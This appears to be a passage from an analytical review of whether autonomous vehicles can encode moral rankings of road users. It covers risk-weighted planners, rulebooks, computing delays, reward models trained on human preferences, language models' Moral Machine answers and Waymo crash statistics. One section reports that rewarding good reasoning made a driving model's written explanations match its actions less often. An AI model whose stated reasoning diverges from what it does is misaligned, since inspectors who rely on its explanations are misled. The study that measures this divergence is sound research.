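*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner, with open code, that combines a limit with weighted costs. The planner first estimates a risk for every road user on every candidate path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner uses the highest value along the path.

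The harm estimate depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian gains about 95 per cent of the car's original speed and the car loses about 5 per cent. A formula fitted to American crash records uses this change and the area of impact to estimate the probability of serious injury. The formula has separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles, and age and gender are deliberately left out.

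The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. It considers a path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level only when no path at a better level remains. If fully valid paths exist, the planner compares them by their total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If none exist, it minimises the cost of risk alone, so it can always choose a path.

The cost of risk combines four principles:

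$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so unequal risks cost more.
- J_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable it is.
- J_R reduces the importance of risk to people who are responsible for creating it, such as those who break traffic rules, but never to zero.

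Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that did not consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenes, weighting the principles equally. They left out responsibility because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. Among each planner's 100 highest risks, the ethical planner's risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than the selfish planner's, and the risks to its own passengers were similar or slightly higher. In simulated crashes, the two planners caused about the same total harm to people outside the car, but there were few crashes to compare.

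Equal weights can also lead the planner to put one person at greater risk without making anyone safer. Suppose one person faces a risk of 2 per cent and another faces none. The average risk is 1 and the difference is 2, for a total of 3. A second path leaves the first person's risk unchanged and raises the other's to 1 per cent, so the average is 1.5 and the difference is 1, for a total of 2.5. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the planner takes the second because its total is lower. Giving equality less than half the weight of average risk removes the problem. Geisslinger and colleagues offered equal weights only as an illustration and left the real values to public agreement, but hardly anyone who voted for "equal weight for equality" would expect this result.

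### Rulebooks

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, chose to rank rules instead of weighting them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that scores how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy a collision would transfer to human bodies, so that the car still slows down as much as it can when it can't avoid hitting someone.

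A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic ordering. A rulebook can also leave the order of two rules open for the manufacturer to settle. Censi and colleagues suggest one international rulebook to which each country adds its own rules and priorities, which would let the same software follow different national rankings. A rulebook doesn't class any outcome as infeasible, so if every outcome is terrible, the planner still picks the least terrible one.

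The engineers tested this on an unavoidable collision. While a test car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), they fed its planning software false data showing two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The engineers then changed one line of the ranking, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that would be somebody else's. With that change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, with a harder impact.

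Censi and colleagues had to limit the car's braking to 3.5 m/s² to make the collision unavoidable. At 7.85 m/s², the maximum for a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car could have stopped before reaching either vehicle, even after a 0.3-second delay. The test is good evidence that software can apply a ranking in a dilemma, but it also suggests that it is hard to get a car into one.

Most of the rules in a rulebook are about ordinary driving. nuTonomy's code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

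### Tiny differences at the top of a ranking

Other researchers have ranked road users. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a framework that reduces the collision risk of each road user in order of priority. Its worst results occur because it never accepts more risk to a cyclist in order to protect a motorist. In the example with the fallen cyclist, the car crosses into the opposite lane to reduce the cyclist's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which adds four percentage points to the risk of the people in the oncoming car. Someone who says that cyclists come first probably wouldn't want the car to do this.

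In an abstract version from Halder and colleagues, a plan with costs of 3.005 and 100 beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2 under a strict ranking. They propose rounding each cost into bands so that small differences become ties. With bands half a percentage point wide, the example looks like this.

| Path | Cyclist's band | Oncoming car's band | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 6 | 1 | 97 |
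| Edge over | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Cross over | 2 | 12 | 44 |

The last column is 16 times the cyclist's band plus the oncoming car's band. As long as the car's band stays below 16, it can never outweigh a difference in the cyclist's band, just as the units in a two-digit number can never outweigh the tens. Rounding therefore turns the ranking into a weighted sum, which ordinary planning software can handle. The car edges over the centre line, as it did with equal weights. Someone still has to choose the width of the bands, which determines how much risk to a cyclist is treated as too little to matter.

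The planner that Halder and colleagues tested ranks twelve requirements, from the car's physical limits and avoiding collisions down to keeping to a schedule. It would be little use in a dilemma crash, because it checks only whether a path causes a collision, not how severe the collision is. Brushing a fence and running over a child both count as one violation, so if every path ends in a collision, the planner chooses between paths using lower-ranked requirements, such as making way for an ambulance. Designers could grade collisions more finely, and Halder and colleagues point out that the requirements could be divided differently, but they did not test a ranking of victims.

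### Computing time

The obvious way to follow a ranking is to optimise the most important aim, fix the result as a constraint, then optimise the next aim, and so on. This takes a separate calculation for each rank. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, Halder and colleagues found that this step-by-step method took an average of 4.9 seconds per plan, compared with 0.38 seconds for their single-score method. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 metres in 4.9 seconds and about 5 metres in 0.38 seconds.

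The slower method also failed to find any path in 51.3 per cent of scenes. A valid path always existed, because the path from the previous step satisfies the constraints it creates, but the planner's random variations missed it and every other valid path. When both methods produced a plan, the plans were almost equally good.

The step-by-step method can also lock in a poor path before it reaches the lower ranks, a weakness Penlington and colleagues try to fix. Their planner starts with all the aims in one weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights of the less important ones, so the result approaches the ranking. They tested it on recorded traffic from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. It matched the step-by-step method in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. In a few of the others, the step-by-step method did badly, and twice it drove off the road and stopped.

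In 15 versions of a scene in which another vehicle cut in, the new planner did better than the older method in 13, if small differences counted as ties. But averaged over all 15, it violated the top-ranked rule, on collisions and clearance, more than the older method did. The older method would have won a strict comparison of those averages, so which planner follows the ranking better depends on how large a difference must be to count.

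| System | Form of preference | Test | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censi and colleagues | Ranked rules | Three staged scenes | Not reported |
| Geisslinger and colleagues | Weights and a risk limit | 2,000 simulated scenes | Not reported |
| Penlington and colleagues | Weights that approach a ranking | 165 simulated scenes | Not reported |
| Halder and colleagues | Ranking rounded into bands | 1,750 simulated scenes | 0.38 seconds |

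Penlington and colleagues made a new plan for every 0.1 seconds of driving, but they did so in a simulator, which can be paused until the planner finishes. Planning took 0.38 seconds on a powerful workstation, which is too slow for a car on the road that updates its plan ten times a second. Very little of that time is spent ranking the 11,000 paths. The planner must first predict the consequences of each path, and a planner with no moral preferences would have to do that too. A car can also start braking before the calculation finishes.

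### Choices that flip between plans

A planner that starts afresh several times a second may also switch back and forth between manoeuvres. Suppose the estimate of the cyclist's risk on the middle path goes from 1.00 to 1.01 per cent and back to 0.99 over three plans. With half-point bands, the second estimate falls into the next band, so the car plans to edge over, then to cross into the opposite lane, then to edge over again. It loses distance and grip with each change, and may carry out neither manoeuvre properly.

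Any method can change its choice when two options are nearly tied. With a weighted cost, near-ties occur only between paths that are about equally bad by the designer's measure. In the example, the cyclist's risk on the middle path would have to rise by half a percentage point before the equally weighted planner changed its choice. A planner using ranked rules can switch paths after a change of a hundredth of a percentage point, tripling the risk to the people in the oncoming car.

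Unstable recognition makes this worse if the ranking depends on the type of road user ahead. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, summarise the official investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car detected her about six seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never formed a sensible plan to avoid her. A ranking that puts pedestrians above vehicles would have moved her up and down the order with every new label, although a moral ranking was not the problem in this crash.

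Starting each plan from the previous one reduces flipping between plans, and Penlington and colleagues call this standard practice. They switched it off for the cut-in scenes so that the old plan could not bias the new decision. The same bias could keep a car on its path after a better one opened up, so a designer has to decide how much to favor steadiness over switching to a better path.

### Google's coarse ranking

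Google's self-driving cars apparently used a simple ranking by late 2015. On 1 December that year, Chris Urmson, who led the project, spoke at Volpe, the US Department of Transportation's research centre in Massachusetts. According to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, he explained that the system tried hardest to avoid vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. He also said that a car could not make a moral judgment about one person's worth against another's, such as "convict versus nun".

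Google's ranking shows that a collision-preference hierarchy can be built. Sensors can usually tell its three categories apart, and it needs no estimate of anyone's age or character. *Why Autonomous Cars Aren't Hit by the Trolley Problem* (Murphy and Rubenstein, 2016) cites the same ranking, yet argues that programmers cannot give cars rules about whom to hit because the cars learn their behaviour from data. Google's engineers had evidently found a way to give cars such rules, at least at this level of detail.

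The counterexample is limited because Urmson was describing a fleet of 53 test vehicles in 2015, and the report gives no sign that the ranking was ever used in a crash. The newspaper paraphrased the ranking, so it is unclear whether the order was strict or pedestrians just had a larger weight. The ranking also leaves out the car's passengers and gives no way to choose between two pedestrians.

### Infeasible or only contestable

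Rankings can be built into a motion planner. nuTonomy and Google both described rankings in the software of their test cars, and the research planners can follow more elaborate ones in simulation. *Learning to Drive Ethically* credits such methods with verifiable safety guarantees. These guarantees can show that the planner follows its ranking given its own estimates, but they cannot make the estimates correct. Ranking people by age or status therefore remains out of reach, whichever formula the planner uses.

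The third premise of the argument from encoding is that preferences turned into numbers or rules produce choices that the people who hold them would reject. This premise holds only in a weaker form. Each method does produce such choices, but each can be repaired with a larger weight, a fallback for when no path is within the limits, or a wider band for ties. Every repair adds a number that somebody has to defend. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse made the range of possible answers explicit in a 2020 design for inevitable collisions. It orders the same eight ethical concerns differently under six ethical theories, and a car could use any of the six.

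Agreement seems to be greatest on the highest-ranked rules. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules, for instance when a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Censi and colleagues likewise regarded every priority below human safety as open to discussion. But "safety first" leaves open whose safety is meant and how small a difference in risk is worth acting on. Engineers can therefore encode explicit preferences for broad categories of road user, but the details are open to dispute, and most of the disputed details are numbers that people have never had to state.

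## Training a neural network to follow moral preferences

Engineers can write a moral preference into a motion planner because the planner has a formula with numbers they can change. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into a driving path, has no such formula. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains that training replaces the hand-designed links between sensing, prediction and planning.

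Training usually starts from recordings of human drivers. The software shows the network a scene, compares the network's path with the one the driver took, and slightly adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. After many scenes, the network drives much like the people in the recordings, but no single parameter stands for "cyclist" or "pedestrian". An engineer who wanted an injury to a cyclist to count twice as much could not simply double a number and would have to retrain the network with different examples or a different goal.

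Many driverless cars now work this way. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo used end-to-end training to produce the model that controls its commercial cars, as did its rivals Tesla and Wayve.

### Where a preference could enter

Developers still have four ways to influence whom such a car would protect:

- Examples: the network copies human drivers and picks up whatever values their driving reflects. Teslarati reports that Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, favours this approach. He wrote that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and that human driving data teaches them human values.
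- A reward: the network tries out actions in a simulator and receives a score for each. Roff thinks the real ethical questions lie here, in the objectives that engineers choose for a learning system.
- A separate module: a second, smaller network takes over in an emergency and picks the manoeuvre.
- A check on the output: other software inspects each path the network proposes and can reject it.

People who say moral preferences are "hard to encode in real time" may mean any of four problems. The car may have too little time to compute a moral judgment. Dilemma crashes may be too rare for a network to learn from. A network trained on human preferences may learn something that people do not want. Or nobody may be able to check what it has learned. Only the first problem concerns the moments before a crash, since training and testing happen months earlier.

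### Computing time

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning in words before they choose a path. NVIDIA's researchers found that this reduced path errors by 12 per cent in difficult scenes, but it also slowed the model. On a powerful graphics processor, their model, Alpamayo-R1, took 99 milliseconds with the reasoning and 29 without it. It needed 20 milliseconds to process its input, 70 to write 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and 9 to produce a path.

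The model can run much more slowly on other hardware. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, timed the public version on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer. It took about four seconds to produce one path because it generated only ten tokens a second, compared with more than 500 in NVIDIA's own test.

Many developers therefore pair a slow model that reasons with a fast one that steers, a design that *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces to the psychological theory of fast and slow thinking. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a pairing in the company's own cars. Designers have divided the work in several ways:

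- Two speeds at once: Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, had a model with seven billion parameters update its summary of the scene five times a second. A much smaller network read the summary and the newest camera image, and issued a path 20 times a second.
- Reasoning only when needed: the planner in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) decides for each scene whether to reason. It averaged 430 milliseconds, compared with 520 when it always reasoned and 402 when it never did. *ASSCG* (2026) presents a similar switch, which cut the average delay from about 350 to 270 milliseconds.
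- Reasoning that the car can interrupt: the model in *RAD-LAD* (2026) can always produce a valid path in one pass and reasons first only if there is time. It plans ten times a second, whereas most earlier language-based planners managed two or three.

| System | Delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 without reasoning | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| Li and colleagues' fast network | 32 ms | 0.4 m |
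| Alpamayo-R1 with reasoning | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| ASSCG's switch | 270 ms | 3.8 m |
| Dual-process planner | 430 ms | 6.0 m |
| Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark | about 4 s | 56 m |

The systems ran on different computers and did different tasks, so the table shows what is possible but does not rank the designs. The quickest systems are fast enough for a planner that updates ten times a second. A car can also do the slow part of a moral judgment before anything goes wrong. Once the slow model has detected a group of children on the pavement, the fast network can use that information if one of them runs into the road.

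A faster system or more reasoning does not guarantee better driving. Li and colleagues' system completed an average of 94 per cent of its simulated routes, compared with 37 per cent for an older system that reused old commands at every second step. But it hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the older system, partly because it got far enough to meet more traffic. The dual-process planner was more accurate when it reasoned selectively (80.1 per cent) than when it always reasoned (77.9 per cent). In one simple scene, the planner using full reasoning identified a hazard that did not exist and chose a needlessly cautious manoeuvre.

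### Learning from rare events

NVIDIA's researchers had 80,000 hours of driving data from more than 1,700 cities, yet they write that end-to-end networks remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where examples are sparse. Adding more data from ordinary driving may not help much. When they increased the training data from 500,000 to 2 million video clips, the average path error fell by less than 1 per cent, although that average covers mostly ordinary scenes and might not reflect improvement on rare ones.

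Another drawback of copying human drivers is that they mostly react by reflex when they are about to crash. Even a large collection of real dilemma crashes would therefore record what people do in a panic rather than what they would choose on reflection.

A reward does not depend on what drivers did. *Learning to Drive Ethically* presents EthicAR, a network that learns by trial and error in a simulator and chooses a target speed and position for a conventional controller to follow. It earns rewards for safe and efficient driving, and pays a separate cost for exposing people to risk. That cost combines the average risk, the inequality of risk and the worst possible harm, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. Training looks for the driving policy π that solves

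$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

where J is the expected total reward, D is the expected total ethical cost and η is a limit set by the designer. In practice, the software puts a price on risk, which rises when the network exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below.

The cost was close to zero at most moments and occasionally jumped, so a network that studied its past experience at random would seldom see a dangerous moment. EthicAR instead replays some moments more often than others. The priority of a moment is

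$$p = \omega_r |\delta_r| + \omega_c |\delta_c|$$

where δ_r and δ_c are the network's errors in predicting reward and cost, and the weights ω_r and ω_c shift as training goes on. A near miss that the network failed to foresee has a large δ_c, so it comes up again and again.

The researchers trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table uses the same 0-to-1 risk measure as Geisslinger and colleagues and shows results for the strictest cost limit.

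| Version | Risk to others | Risk to its own car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a simple penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR without priority replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| EthicAR without memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| EthicAR counting only risk to its own car | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Full EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Replaying the rare moments more than halved the risk to others, from 0.165 to 0.071. This is good evidence that a network can learn from infrequent events if they appear in its data. But the version trained to protect only its own car also imposed little risk on others, so much of the improvement seems to come from general caution. The results also varied a lot between scenes, and the simulated car always perceived its surroundings correctly.

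The scenes came from ordinary traffic and contained near misses, not dilemma crashes. In one scene on a narrow road, the full version of EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist, while the version without an ethical cost squeezed past. EthicAR also treated all road users equally, so the experiment did not test whether a network can learn to rank them.

Developers can fill the gap with artificial scenes, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with their edited recordings. A simulator could produce thousands of dilemma crashes, but someone would still have to label the better outcome of each one, and people disagree about which outcome that is.

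### The Ethical Decision Head

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers the way those people would. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to dilemma crashes. Its module is meant to take over from a car's main driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and to choose whether to go straight, swerve left or swerve right.

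The team wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. The module received each scenario as a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians it would hit in each direction. A codebook defined the correct answer as the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The correct answer was to go left in 100 scenarios, straight ahead in 60 and right in 40.

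Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, then looked at pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. The reward model learned from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The module then trained for two million steps, which covered each training scenario about 12,500 times. The reward model supplied 70 per cent of the module's reward, and fixed safety terms supplied the rest.

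When trained on human feedback, the module gave the codebook's answer in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the reward model and trained the module directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They concluded that the raters had favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the module had learned this preference accurately.

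Simple alternatives put these figures in perspective.

| Way of choosing | Agreement with the codebook |
|---|---|
| At random | 33% |
| Module with human feedback | 42.5% |
| Always swerve left | 50% |
| Module without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |
| Pick the smallest of the three pedestrian counts | 100%, apart from ties |

The module with human feedback did worse than a program that always swerves left, though with only 40 tests the difference could be chance. The module without human feedback did worse than a program that compares three numbers, all of which the module also received as input. The two headline figures may not be comparable. The 42.5 per cent is 17 correct answers out of 40, but no whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives the peak of 90.3 per cent, so the peak was probably an average or came from different scenarios.

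The explanation about self-sacrifice is also doubtful. After training with human feedback, the module never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although left was the correct answer in exactly half of them. Mbrice and colleagues report that the module chose self-sacrifice over saving the most people in about half of all scenarios, and these may well be the same cases. They also suggest that people dislike causing harm by acting, but the module still swerved right. Unless the left side had some special meaning for the raters, such as oncoming traffic, it is hard to see what moral view would rule out only one direction. In a caption, Mbrice and colleagues attribute the divergence to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the module having learned those preferences faithfully.

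Even if the raters did prefer self-sacrifice, the codebook was the wrong standard for judging whether the module had learned from them. It would have been better to hold back some of the raters' comparisons and measure how often the reward model predicted them. Two raters are also very few for this method, because they can only agree or disagree on each pair, which reveals little about how strong a preference is. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their findings may apply only to these two people.

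The software also disabled braking, so going straight meant hitting people at full speed, when a real car could at least have slowed down.

The module failed under far easier conditions than a real car would face. It did not have to recognise people, for example. Computing time does not explain the failure, because the part that picks a direction has about 44,000 parameters and an ordinary processor could run it in well under a millisecond. The result supports the complaint that preference signals can teach the wrong thing, but a study with two raters and 200 scenarios cannot establish that they usually do.

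Hand-written rewards can also mislead. EthicAR lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road, so without its separate ethical cost, leaving the road to avoid a pedestrian would not have improved its score.

### Preferences that language models already have

A driving model that reasons in words may already have moral preferences from its training. Jeon and colleagues found that the public version of Alpamayo uses a language model from Qwen, a family of general-purpose models trained largely on text. Such a model could have absorbed opinions about children and pensioners from that text without anyone at NVIDIA adding them.

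In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) presented the Moral Machine's dilemmas to four families of models, including GPT-4. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but were more uncompromising.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, repeated the exercise in 107 languages. They wrote 460 short dilemmas, had Google Translate convert them, and presented each with its two options in both orders, making 98,440 in all. For each of 19 models they calculated how often it favoured one side on six traits, and measured the distance from human choices:

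$$\text{MIS} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} (p_{h,i} - p_{m,i})^2}$$

Here p_h is the share of human decisions that favoured a given group, such as the young, and p_m is the model's share. The score ranges from 0, a perfect match, to about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6.

Answers also depended on the language. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the closest matches, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Its answers favored animals more in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. Widely spoken languages had no clear advantage over small ones. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) likewise reports that models' biases differ from people's and change with the language. Switching a car's language setting from English to Spanish should not change whom it protects, so a developer would at least have to make the model always reason in the same language.

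A model can be a large distance from human preferences and still choose what most people want. If majorities were in the middle of the ranges that Awad and colleagues found for countries, a car that always sided with the majority on all six traits would score about 0.8. That is worse than the three best models, because the car would never reflect the disagreement within real populations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic, but any fixed ranking would be too. The exaggeration matters most for gender and fitness, where it can turn small human biases into firm rules that many people would reject.

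Newer and larger models come closer to human answers, though the gains from size are slow. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions and found that the distance from human answers fell by about 21 per cent on average with each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length also matched people better, especially among the smaller ones. Since large models and long reasoning are both slow, the models that match people best would tend to answer too late in an emergency. A developer could avoid this delay by collecting a large model's answers in advance, then storing them or using them to train a smaller network.

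Researchers can also steer a model towards a particular country's preferences without retraining it. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used data from the World Values Survey to have a model answer as four imagined residents of a country, three from different age groups and one representing the country as a whole, and then combined the answers. Across 20 countries, this brought six of seven models 10 to 24 per cent closer to national preferences, and the seventh 3 per cent closer. The method needs ten evaluations per dilemma because the model answers once without a persona and once as each of the four residents, with the options in both orders each time. It could give each country its own ranking, but most of the original mismatch remains.

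All of these studies used written dilemmas that stated exactly who would die, so they do not show that a driving model with the same preferences would act on them when it detects people through a camera.

### Checking what a network has learned

An engineer can read a ranking in a planner's code. With a network, she has to infer the ranking from its behaviour, and a short test proves little. If the network makes no mistakes in n tests, the true error rate could, with 95 per cent confidence, still be as high as about

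$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A network that made no errors on Mbrice and colleagues' 40 test scenarios could therefore still have had an error rate of about 7 per cent. Showing that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 scenarios would take about 3,000 tests without an error. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies only to scenes like those tested.

Small changes in the input can also change the answer. Jin and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in five ways and gave them to two models. In about 24 per cent of cases, at most three of the five versions produced the same choice. A car's camera images vary far more than these wordings do, because light, weather and angle change.

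A network's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what the car does, which limits its use for inspecting the network. NVIDIA's researchers compared what Alpamayo-R1 wrote with how it drove, for example by checking whether it slowed down after writing that it would. They repeated the comparison after training the model with different rewards.

| Training | Quality of reasoning | Reasoning matches driving | Close encounters |
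|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good reasoning and for matching it | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| The same two rewards and one for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the model's explanations but made its actions match them less well. An inspector who read only the explanations would have thought the model had improved in every respect. Rewarding the match largely fixed this, but about one case in six still failed. Even a perfect match would show only that the car acted as its explanation described, not that it would rank pedestrians in the intended order in a new scene.

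Checking a network's output doesn't require understanding the network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo (2026) describes a separate safety layer in its cars that monitors every path the main system proposes. That layer is also an AI system, so it needs testing too. But Waymo's main model produces a list of objects and their attributes along with its path. Ordinary code could apply a simple rule to such a list, such as rejecting a swerve towards a pedestrian when the alternative is a fence.

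If the network produces only one path, such a rule can accept it or fall back on something like emergency braking. To apply a ranking, the rule needs several paths to compare. Alpamayo can produce them, but six paths took 13.33 seconds on the DGX Spark because the model generated separate reasoning for each. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 4.10 seconds, mainly by generating the reasoning once and using it for all six, and the paths stayed about as varied as before. The rule still cannot choose the path that would hit the fence if the network never produces it.

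## How often driverless cars meet an unavoidable choice

A moral ranking of victims matters only if the car has to choose between them. According to the argument from rarity, a car that drives carefully almost never has to. Nobody can test this claim directly, because official crash data do not label dilemma crashes, in which every possible manoeuvre ends in a collision and different manoeuvres harm different people. The data do show how often driverless cars crash and who hits whom, which puts a rough upper limit on how common dilemma crashes could be.

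### What crash reports leave out

Companies in the United States must report crashes involving driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report from September 2026. A fast-moving SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes of traffic and came towards a Waymo from the wrong direction. The Waymo slowed, and the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital, reportedly with serious injuries. To decide whether this was a dilemma crash, an investigator would need to know whether the Waymo could have steered out of the way and whether anyone would have been in its new path. The narrative covers neither point and does not give the Waymo's speed.

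The form's fixed fields are no more help. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of another Waymo report, they include injury severity, the weather, airbags and what the car was doing before the crash, but not what else it could have done.

California collects its own crash reports, which manufacturers also fill in. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract data from 970 of them, dated October 2014 to March 2026. The extracted data lacked the self-driving car's speed in 76 per cent of cases, its lane in 76 per cent, and the other party's speed in 88 per cent. Some of these gaps may come from the extraction, because the researchers told the model to leave a field blank when it was less than 50 per cent confident. But without speeds and positions, nobody can calculate whether a car could have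 stopped or steered clear.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its mileage and its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
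|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, when human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. For all injury crashes, the figures are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers.

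Waymo bases the human benchmark on police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles that people drove there. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

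The comparison has other limits. Waymo is assessing its own cars. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a lower rate than theirs does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. It reports no separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to produce a reliable one. It also does not say who was at fault in the crashes.

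Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, which matters particularly for dilemmas. In October 2025, one of its cars made a routing error, drove onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV tried to go around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count. The comparison would also exclude a crash in which a driverless car protected its passengers by forcing two other vehicles into each other.

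### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had travelled about 50 million miles, giving a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The institute found that this was 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million.

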